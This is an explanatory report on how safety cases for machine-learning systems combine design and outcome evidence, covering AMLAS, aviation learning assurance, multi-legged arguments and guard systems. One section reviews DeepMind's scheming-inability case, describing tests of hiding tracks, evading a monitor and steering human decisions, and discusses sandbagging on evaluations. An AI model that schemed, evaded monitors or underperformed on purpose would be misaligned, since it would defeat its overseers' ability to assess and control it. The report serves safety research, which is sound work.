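For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose a standard type of network, YOLO, because it has worked in other driving systems. They suggest starting from weights already trained for an autonomous truck. The developers then train many candidates, test them on internal images and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. They log each decision and the reason for it.

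In the AMLAS template, the development log supports the claim that the development approach was sound, and the internal test results support a separate claim that the chosen network meets its requirements. But many of the choices recorded in the log will have been made because an option scored well, so a reviewer who gives credit for both claims is partly counting the same scores twice.

AMLAS does require another kind of independence. The people who verify the finished network must use images that its developers have never seen, and for more critical systems they may need to work in a separate team or organisation. This stops developers from tuning the network to the final test, even by accident. It makes the outcome evidence more trustworthy but provides no evidence about the design.

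### One label for proofs and tests

In the model verification stage, AMLAS requires at least one check for each safety requirement. The check can be a test on unseen images, a formal proof or both. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a short guidance page, offers a similar choice between "dynamic testing" and "static analysis of the learned algorithm" (examining it without running it).

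A safety case can therefore state that a network passed verification when its developers have done only outcome validation. AMLAS calls for developers to explain their choice of methods, so a careful reader can find out what they did from that explanation, but can't tell from the word "verification" alone. In practice the word will often mean testing, because many networks used in industry are too large for current formal methods, as Paterson and colleagues accept.

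These tests also differ from the random trials that the 3/p rule requires. Paterson and colleagues want the verification images to include more than the usual share of realistic but difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. Such images are good for finding faults, but the miss rate on them does not estimate the miss rate on the road. A safety case that needs that estimate also needs a random sample.

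They combine proof and testing to assess the effect of fog. Their tool, DeepCert, represents fog as a mathematical change to an image, with a number for the fog's thickness. For each verification image, the tool can establish how thick the fog may get before the network misreads the sign. In an illustrative graph, the detector's score falls below 0.90 when the thickness passes 0.5. If the thickness of fog on the car's routes never exceeds 0.5, the developers can argue that the detector is robust to fog.

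A proof about fog is better than one about arbitrary changes to pixels, because drivers encounter fog. But the argument combines a theory of how fog alters an image, a mathematical proof, and a set of labelled photographs. It also needs observations to show that the formula resembles real fog and that a fog level of 0.5 is thicker than any the car will meet. The proof and the ordinary test use the same labelled photographs, so a reviewer can't treat the two as independent reasons to trust the detector.

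AMLAS also lets developers go back after a failed check to collect more data, retrain the network or reconsider the requirement itself. Retraining is harmless if they repeat the checks on fresh images. But if they relax a requirement because the network can't meet it, they have used outcomes to set the standard. The team that verified the ACAS Xu networks did much the same when it accepted behaviour it had expected to rule out.

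### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation has a stronger tradition of checking designs. In conventional flight software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They can't do this with trained weights, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed learning assurance, a set of planned checks on the data, the training process and the resulting model. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE formed a joint group to produce a corresponding industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

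Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and the matching checks up the other. EASA's diagram for learned systems is a W, because developers check the model after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware. Engineers can check the conversion against an exact standard, which training lacks, because the trained model defines the correct output for every input. This resembles code verification. It can show that the converted model matches the trained one, but not that the trained model performs well.

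In its guidance, EASA asks developers for quantified guarantees that the model will generalise to new data. For a large network, the tightest guarantees come from testing the finished network on fresh data, so the most important evidence about its weights concerns outcomes.

### DeepMind's scheming-inability case

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for networks trained on labelled examples, not for large language models. Developers of frontier models have published few safety cases, but Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind included one in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). The case covers the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company and concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

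DeepMind did not try to show that the model's goals were the right ones. It argued that the model could not do severe harm even if they were wrong:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- Therefore it could not cause severe harm by scheming.

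DeepMind based the requirement for stealth on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be equally skilled to do so.

DeepMind supported the claim about Gemini with tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team led by Stephen Barrett, describes them in detail. Of the five stealth tests, one required the model to tamper with records to hide what it had done, another to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor would not notice, a third to break rules over a long task without being caught, and a fourth to steer a person towards a bad decision. DeepMind compared the results with those of human participants.

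In the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model worked as an agent on a Linux computer. In nine of them, it could finish its task only if it noticed that it first had to change a configuration file. In the other two, it had to repair a broken tool or find information in the computer's logs.

Gemini did badly on most of these tests, including hiding its tracks and evading the monitor, which the reviewers considered the best measures of stealth. It did better at influencing people. In the decision test, current models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. DeepMind concluded that the model was almost certainly incapable of severe harm through scheming, and expected this to hold for its immediate successors for about four months. That period has long passed, so the case is now useful mainly as an example of how to argue for safety.

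### From failed tests to a missing ability

The reviewers asked three separate questions that a single test score can't answer: whether the tasks measured the right ability, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether this meant it would lack the ability in use. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in deployment.

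They asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They gave no numbers, because any numbers would be subjective, but invented ones show why the support can be weak. Suppose a model without situational awareness would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail 10% of the time. If the model fails, a reviewer who thought both possibilities equally likely beforehand should be about 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness.

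But a model with awareness could fail because it uses tools badly or gives up too early. If it would fail 60% of the time for reasons like these, the same result should raise the reviewer's confidence only from 50% to about 61%.

Repeating similar tests doesn't help much, because a model that fails one for an unrelated reason will probably fail the others too. Nine of the eleven awareness tests follow the same pattern, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Most of the tests also ran in a single session, so they could not reveal awareness that builds up as a model accumulates notes about its surroundings.

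A model could also fail the tests on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no attempt to rule it out. Sandbagging is especially damaging to this argument because it can make both sets of tests wrong together, and the argument relies on at least one of them correctly showing that the model lacks an ability. If each set had a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that an ability was missing, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the model has both abilities and is hiding them, the chance that both sets are wrong is at least 5%, and adding more tests of the same sort would not lower that minimum.

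### What design evidence does the case contain?

DeepMind's evidence about the model itself is almost entirely behavioural. The reviewers point out that DeepMind didn't use interpretability methods to look for abilities the model hadn't displayed. The published argument also doesn't draw on the training data, the training method or any account of why Gemini should lack these abilities. A reader can't tell from the tests alone whether the model lacks situational awareness or has it and didn't act on it.

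The argument's premise about what a model would need to cause severe harm doesn't depend on Gemini's test results. It works like the theory in a simulation, because it connects what the tests measured to the harm people care about. Checking this premise would be part of design verification. The reviewers checked it and found it poorly supported.

DeepMind described its evidence about human oversight as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short comparison with employees. They offered two counterexamples in which ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change, so nobody needed stealth to cause harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market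 in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike example gives good reason to doubt that normal oversight reliably prevents severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss fell below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe economic harm. Both were accidents, so they don't directly show how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need. But if reviewers inside a company can approve a disastrous change by mistake, a saboteur may not have to hide very well.

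DeepMind cited two works to support the claim that situational awareness is needed. According to the reviewers, one of them also discusses ways misaligned models could fail without it, and neither establishes how much awareness is enough to be dangerous.

A reviewer would also expect a description of the system. The published case didn't specify which tools Gemini could use, what information it could retain between sessions or who would check its work. It didn't even make clear whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a typical deployment with eleven components, including memory, tools, access rules, monitors and the people who approve the work. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these components, the language model. This gap has little to do with epistemic opacity, because people design the other ten components and engineers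 can inspect them with ordinary methods.

The six reviewers had limited time, about one day a week for three months, and little contact with DeepMind. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias toward showing it was safe. They also judged the safety case by the standards of a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had published it as research. Their findings show that the argument didn't establish its conclusion, not that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

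### Seven kinds of evidence, or one?

The reviewers criticised DeepMind for relying on a single type of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven families of evidence that a developer could draw on for more variety. The table gives an example of each family for the pedestrian detector and classifies that example by the definitions used here.

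| Family | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Detection rate on unseen images | Outcome |
| Operational or field data | Near misses on the road | Outcome |
| Comparative | Fewer misses than the previous detector | Outcome |
| Formal methods | Proof of a limit on the network's output | Design, if the limit has independent support |
| Mechanistic | An account of how the network recognises people | Depends on how researchers confirmed it |
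| Expert-driven | An engineer's opinion that the detector is ready | Depends on what the engineer looked at |
| Model-based | A simulated street with simulated pedestrians | Usually mixed |

Lee and colleagues intend these families as different ways of looking at evidence, and they expect real evidence to fall into several at once, so a developer can't show that evidence is independent by counting families. Suppose the detector finds 99% of pedestrians in a test. The developer reports the figure, compares it with the old detector's result on the same images, asks an expert who has read both results for an opinion, and adds an account of the network that researchers adjusted until it predicted the same results. The safety case contains evidence from four families, but all of it depends on one set of labelled images.

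### Must safety be designed in?

Feakins and colleagues think that when developers write a safety case is a more basic problem than which tests they choose. Engineers traditionally begin a safety case when they begin the design and update it until the system is retired. They identify hazards, change the design to reduce them and record why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Much of the work on safety cases for frontier models, however, concerns only the decision to deploy a finished system. In their view, a developer who writes the case at the end can no longer use it to guide the design.

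Feakins and colleagues give examples of decisions that belong in a safety case from the start. A developer worried about chemical or biological weapons could change what goes into a model's training. Before building a new type of model, managers could consider whether better performance would justify making the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues reject other researchers' suggestion that arguments about training and organisational culture matter mainly for less capable systems. They think the more capable a system is, the more it needs a careful organisation around it.

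They also criticize the form of the argument. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. Barrett's team found the same fault in DeepMind's case. Without that argument, readers often can't tell whether a test result is meant to show what a model did, what it can do or how it works.

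Recording a design decision doesn't show that it made a system safer, though Feakins and colleagues are right that careful decisions can. Suppose a developer removes all documents about a dangerous virus from the training data. A reviewer can verify the removal by searching the files, without running the model. But the model might still work out the missing information from general biology. The developer has to test the model for this because they have no theory that could rule it out, unlike an aircraft engineer, who can calculate the strength of a thicker wing spar.

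They also object to dividing a safety case into parts such as a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions made at one stage affect the others. This objection doesn't apply to separating design from outcomes, because a developer can consider the whole life of a system together and still record, for each piece of evidence, whether it depends on the system's performance.

### Testing the decision-maker's understanding

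A safety case can be complete on paper and still leave the person who approves the system with little understanding of its risks. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this is becoming more common, because developers work under time pressure and AI tools can now write convincing safety documents that nobody has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that organisations assess understanding directly.

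Under their proposal, the decision-maker has to understand the decision, how it is framed, the justification for believing the system safe, and the system in its setting. For each, she has to show she can explain it, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. She also records what she doesn't understand and whether that matters. A separate document evaluates whether the justification is consistent, rests on evidence and agrees with outside knowledge. It also lists the argument's simplifications and evaluates whether each is true enough for the decision.

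They tried the method on a fictional robot company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code, and on a published argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They report that looking for gaps in understanding improved the engineering by leading them to change the system and the argument for its safety. But they did not give anyone the tests they devised of the decision-maker's understanding, so it is unclear whether the tests would distinguish someone who understands a system from someone who has prepared good answers.

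The proposal would stop an executive from mistaking behavioural tests for knowledge of the network's design, but it would not make the network less opaque. She could do well on every test of her understanding by explaining accurately that nobody knows how the weights produce the model's behaviour and that the safety case rests on eleven behavioural tests, nine of which are very similar. Barrett and colleagues themselves suggest that an inability to understand highly advanced AI may be useful to understand.

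### Are outcome-based cases the best available?

Developers who rely mainly on outcomes have a reasonable defence, because it makes little sense to demand proof that a model meets a specification if no specification covers the dangerous behaviour. Lee and colleagues explain why the traditional approach used for aircraft doesn't transfer easily to language models. Aircraft engineers design a system to a detailed specification, analyse how its parts can fail and show that it behaves as specified. Developers of a language model train it on a simple task, such as predicting the next word, and discover its abilities afterwards. They often have no agreed right answer to compare its output with, so they compare it with people or older systems that nobody certified. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

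DeepMind's choice to claim inability also has advantages. Tests can at least provide evidence against that claim, whereas nobody knows how to prove that a model has the right goals. If Gemini had easily hidden its tracks and evaded the monitor, DeepMind would have learned that it could no longer make this argument. The reviewers praised the company for stating its argument clearly, listing many of its weaknesses and releasing its tests for others to use. They could not have found most of the faults they did without that openness.

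However, success on one of these tests shows that a model has an ability, while failure shows only that the model didn't use it on that occasion. Outcome tests therefore provide better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, which is what a safety case has to show.

The defence is also strongest for the weights and much weaker for the rest of the system. DeepMind could have specified the model's tools, permissions and human supervision without any advance in interpretability. Developers can check that the version they tested is the version they deploy, which is relevant to the third condition of separation. They can also state in advance what would invalidate a safety case. This is particularly important for an inability argument that depends on the model lacking abilities such as planning, creativity and an understanding of other people's beliefs. These abilities can make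 a model stealthier, but they also make it more useful, so developers are usually working to improve them in the next model.

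## How could a safety case keep the two kinds of evidence apart?

In the 1990s, the British defence standard Def Stan 00-55 suggested that developers of safety-critical military software support their claims with both a logical proof about the program and statistics from running it. Engineers call each line of argument for the same claim an argument leg, and they hope that one leg will still support the claim if the other is flawed. But Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, found no formal theory of how much confidence a second leg should add, and tried to start developing one.

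### What a second leg adds

Suppose a reviewer thinks a pedestrian detector is equally likely to be safe enough or not. A design check then gives a result that is ten times as likely if the detector is safe enough as if it isn't. Her odds rise from 1 to 1 to 10 to 1, which is 90.9% confidence. If a road test gives an equally favourable result, and the two results are independent, she can multiply by ten again, which gives odds of 100 to 1, or 99.0% confidence. The results are independent if, for someone who already knew whether the detector was safe enough, the design check result wouldn't help predict the road test result.

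If the second result only repeats the first, the odds that the detector is safe stay at 10 to 1, which means a 9.1% chance that it is unsafe. A reviewer who multiplies the odds as if the results were independent will put that chance at 1.0%. Partial repetition also causes a large error. Suppose 90% of safe detectors and 9% of unsafe ones pass each check, but half the time the second result is a copy of the first. Two passes then give odds of about 17 to 1, or a 5.4% chance that the detector is unsafe.

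Two legs of a safety argument can overlap because they share assumptions as well as data. Bloomfield and Littlewood give the example of a protection system that handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. The testers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, if the test demands are typical of real ones. If they are only 99% sure of that, their doubt about the failure rate rises from 1% to about 2%, and more tests of the same kind can't bring it below 1%.

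A proof depends instead on having the right specification. In another of their examples, testing alone leaves a doubt of 19% and the proof alone leaves 10%. If the doubts are independent, the two together leave 1.9%. But if the testers' assumptions are wrong whenever the specification is wrong, adding the tests to the proof leaves the doubt at 10%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood expect some dependence of this kind, because people who have misunderstood one thing about a system have probably misunderstood others. Bringing in different people may not remove it. They cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. The study found that physicists had been overconfident about the accuracy of their results, even though colleagues and rivals were checking them.

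One kind of dependence between the legs is useful. If a test finds a fault of a kind the proof ruled out, the proof leg has failed completely, and the developers have to rely on testing alone. Because their record now includes a failure, they need 6,635 successful demands instead of 4,603 to support the same claim.

### How an explanation can repeat a test

Mechanistic interpretability makes it easy to double count evidence by accident. Suppose researchers want to show that the detector recognises people by their outlines. Using 50,000 labelled images that the developers kept out of training, they write an explanation that predicts which people the detector will find. The explanation predicts badly at first, so they add a rule for people behind cars, then an exception for umbrellas, and stop when it matches the detector's results on 99% of the images. The developers then test the detector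 on the same images, and it finds 99% of the people. Their safety case presents the explanation as evidence about the design and the detection rate as evidence about outcomes.

The researchers would probably have reached a good match whether or not the detector was safe. If it can't detect people on horseback, and none of the images shows a rider, the explanation and the test look just as good as before. The explanation therefore adds almost nothing to the test, so the reviewer should stay near 90.9%.

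Suppose the explanation suggests that the detector relies on pavements, and the developers retrain it until it does better on the test images. The detector is now tuned to those images, so the safety case has lost its outcome evidence as well.

The researchers could avoid both problems by developing the explanation on half of the images and keeping the other half for the test. However, halving the number of images in a test with no misses doubles the lowest miss rate that the developers can rule out. The two legs would also still have one link if the same people labelled both halves.

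### When a second leg lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a mathematical model of an expert who combines a proof with a series of tests. In one case, the proof and the tests each left a doubt of 12% on their own. Together they left 4.5%, which is well below 12% but above the 1.4% that would have remained if the two doubts were independent.

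In another case, adding a successful proof to successful tests left the expert less confident in the claim than the tests alone would have. The expert began with 80.0% confidence. A successful proof alone would have raised this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would have raised it to 99.96%. With both, it rose only to 96.7%, which left nearly ninety times as much doubt as the tests alone.

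This happened because the proof made the expert suspicious of the specification. The expert thought the program was very unlikely to be flawless, so a proof against a correct specification should have succeeded less than 1% of the time. The model also makes the conservative assumption that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. Success was therefore about 118 times as likely if the specification was wrong, and the expert's doubt about the specification rose from 0.03% to 3.9%. The expert also believed that if the specification was wrong, the method for judging the test results was probably wrong too, so the clean tests lost much of their value. Similarly, when a weak student gets full marks, a teacher might check the marking before changing her opinion of the student.

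Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts would hold such beliefs, and admit that some of the numbers look unrealistic, such as the expert's initial 99.97% confidence that the specification was correct. But the reasoning is sound, and it could easily apply to a learned system. A reviewer who hears that a large network has passed every proof should check whether the properties were worth proving.

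### How evidence about the design can replace testing

Independent design evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only about a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10,000 without one. If an engineer has also studied the design and is 95% confident that it has no faults, that chance rises to at least 95%, because a system without faults never fails. The test still adds evidence, because a badly faulty system would probably have failed during it.

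In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe how developers can expand a fleet year by year. If the first small fleet will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to release it. Its operating record then supports a larger fleet in the second year. Early customers bear more risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this is acceptable because the design evidence already makes the initial risk tolerable. The method assumes that neither the system nor its surroundings change in ways that matter.

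Developers cannot claim 95% confidence that a pedestrian detector has no faults, because it misses people in tests. They can avoid this problem by collecting the design evidence on a different component.

### A simple guard for a complex system

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that they contain no faults, so its engineers had to show only that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, and its difficulties led to *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012). The paper analyses a complex system with a backup, or guard, that may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail to prevent the specified danger,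 however long it operates.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the guard is imperfect. The combination can fail only if the complex system fails and the guard is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect guard, which is that it fails every time the complex system does. But whether the guard is perfect is a permanent fact about it, and doesn't make the complex system any more or less likely to fail on a particular demand. An assessor who knows the two probabilities can therefore multiply them:

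probability that both fail on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B

If the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 5% chance that the guard is imperfect, the limit is 10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 20,000 demands. An assessor can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary systems in this way, because the systems tend to fail on the same hard demands.

By the 3/p rule, developers who relied on testing alone would need 60,000 failure-free demands to support a claimed failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. With the guard, they need 3,000 for the complex system, plus design evidence that the guard is probably perfect. Their doubts about the complex system's failure probability and the guard's probability of perfection add up, so if they are 95% sure of each figure, they can be at least 90% sure of the result.

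The two systems can still share a fault, such as a broken sensor or a misunderstanding of what counts as dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability for this and suggest 10⁻⁵, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about shared faults. The total in the example becomes 6 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵, so improving either system further would hardly help.

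A shared fault of this kind caused an emergency in 2005 on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers still counted as healthy, even though it couldn't send commands to the pumps.

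### Why the guard can rarely be a learned component

To argue that a guard is probably perfect, engineers keep it very simple, write a formal specification of the danger and prove that the guard meets it. If the guard fails even once in the final tests, they have to abandon the claim and replace the guard. A detector that finds 99% of pedestrians is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1, and the formula gives no better limit than the complex system's own failure rate. The detector may still prevent many accidents, but developers would have to test it to show how many. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the reasoning to "quasi-perfect" guards in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but a detector that misses one person in 100 is far from quasi-perfect.

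One possible exception is a network as small as those for ACAS Xu, which could perhaps guard against one precisely defined danger. But developers who can define a danger that precisely can often write a short conventional program to check for it.

A monitor that checks a property perfectly still gives little protection if that property is a poor sign of danger. In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 received data showing the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered this implausible, so the monitor treated the data as a sign of an electronic fault and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' displays. The data were correct, because the aircraft had stalled and the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor had worked exactly as specified. They think it makes little sense to demand a near-perfect monitor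 for such a property. How well a property matches the danger varies from one situation to the next, so engineers have to measure it by observation.

Guards are therefore most useful where people can say exactly what must not happen. A conventional navigation system can check whether a drone has left its permitted airspace and steer it back, whatever the drone's neural network commands. A short program can stop an AI agent from spending more than £100 or deleting files outside one folder, but no such program can check whether the agent's advice is subtly meant to mislead. Checking for pedestrians is also difficult, because the guard first has to recognise them.

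Designers can sometimes change the task so that a guard becomes possible. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which could run on its own closed track instead of sharing the road. It would then no longer need sophisticated perception to stay safe.

### Several layers of protection

Where designers can't change the task, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers. They compare this to a nuclear plant, which has a control system for normal running, a limiter that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system as a last resort. The table shows one of their designs for a self-driving car and, under this report's definitions, the main kind of evidence for each part.

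| Part of the car | Job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two different learned perception systems | Build one shared picture of the road | Outcome |
| Learned driving system | Choose what to do next | Outcome |
| Conventional action guard | Check each action against the shared picture | Design for the checks, outcome for the picture |
| Conventional emergency backup | Brake, without relying on the shared picture | Design, supported by trials |

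This design separates the two kinds of evidence by assigning them mostly to different components. The claim that the car is safe depends on the backup, which engineers can verify. The developers only have to show that the learned parts make emergency braking rare enough for people to tolerate, not that those parts are extremely reliable.

Suppose an empty cardboard box is in the road. The main system recognises it and plans to drive over it, but the backup detects only an obstacle and would brake hard. A learned safety layer that also treats the box as an unknown object could change lanes early, so that the backup never has to act.

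The action guard provides less protection than it appears to, because even if its logic is correct, the information it relies on may be wrong. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, so it never predicted her path correctly. A guard using the same information would have had the same problem.

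The backup has limits too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which the automatic brakes on current cars were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. One of their suggestions is to give a car several backups, each designed for a narrow set of conditions such as motorways or slow traffic, and a simple detector to choose between them. Each backup would be easier to verify, but engineers would also have to verify the detector. For many dangers on an ordinary street, nobody yet has a conventional guard that is both thorough and free of constant false alarms.

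### Separating the evidence by procedure

Developers still need evidence about the learned parts, and four procedures can help them keep the two kinds of evidence about those parts separate.

Researchers can set the design claim before seeing any results by writing down which property they will check, how they will check it and what would count as failure. They might predict, for example, that switching off the features that respond to pavements will reduce the detection rate by less than one percentage point. This prevents them from choosing whatever claim the network happens to satisfy. But researchers usually learn what is worth claiming by exploring the network, so a claim written too early may be trivial. They can explore first, on images reserved for that purpose, but this takes extra time and data.

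Once the network passes the design check, the developers can freeze its weights, for the same reason that Pronskikh advises modellers to leave verified parts alone. They can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes, so a reviewer can confirm that the network on the road is the one that passed. For a language model, they also need to freeze the instructions and tools around it, since these affect its behaviour. But a frozen detector doesn't get better at recognising electric scooters when they become popular, and the developers can't correct even an obvious fault without reopening the design check.

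Developers can also give the outcome data to a separate team, which runs the final test and keeps the images secret. This costs money for extra staff and images, and the secrecy gives less protection each time the test is reused. Suppose the developers submit 20 unsafe versions of a detector, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team therefore has to limit the number of attempts or collect new images.

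Keeping a test private also doesn't make it relevant. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which six AI developers compete for customers and high scores. When the simulated tests became private, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrank on most tests but grew on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to investigate, since they chose many of the simulation's features themselves.

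Finally, the developers can repeat both checks after every retraining. This takes the most work for systems that change often, because interpretability work on the old weights may not apply to the new ones. Guards reduce the work considerably. If developers retrain the complex system in the earlier example but leave the guard alone, the proof about the guard still holds, and they need another 3,000 clean demands rather than 60,000 to re-establish p_A.

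### Does separation waste useful feedback?

Engineers could object that these rules keep developers from learning what they most need to know. If the separate team finds that the detector misses people in wheelchairs, hiding this from the people who can fix it would be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. Aviation depends on such feedback, since investigators report each incident and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of the same type.

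Separation lets the team share results with developers and restricts only what the developers can later count as evidence, so the objection is not decisive. The team should report the wheelchair problem at once, and the developers should retrain the detector. The images that revealed the problem then become development data and no longer count as test evidence, so the team needs new images of wheelchair users for the next test.

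New images of wheelchair users are fairly easy to get, but fatal crashes and serious acts of sabotage by an AI system are much rarer, and a developer might wait years for another case to test against. Developers should still use what they learn from such a failure to improve the system, even if they then have to make a weaker claim in the next safety case.
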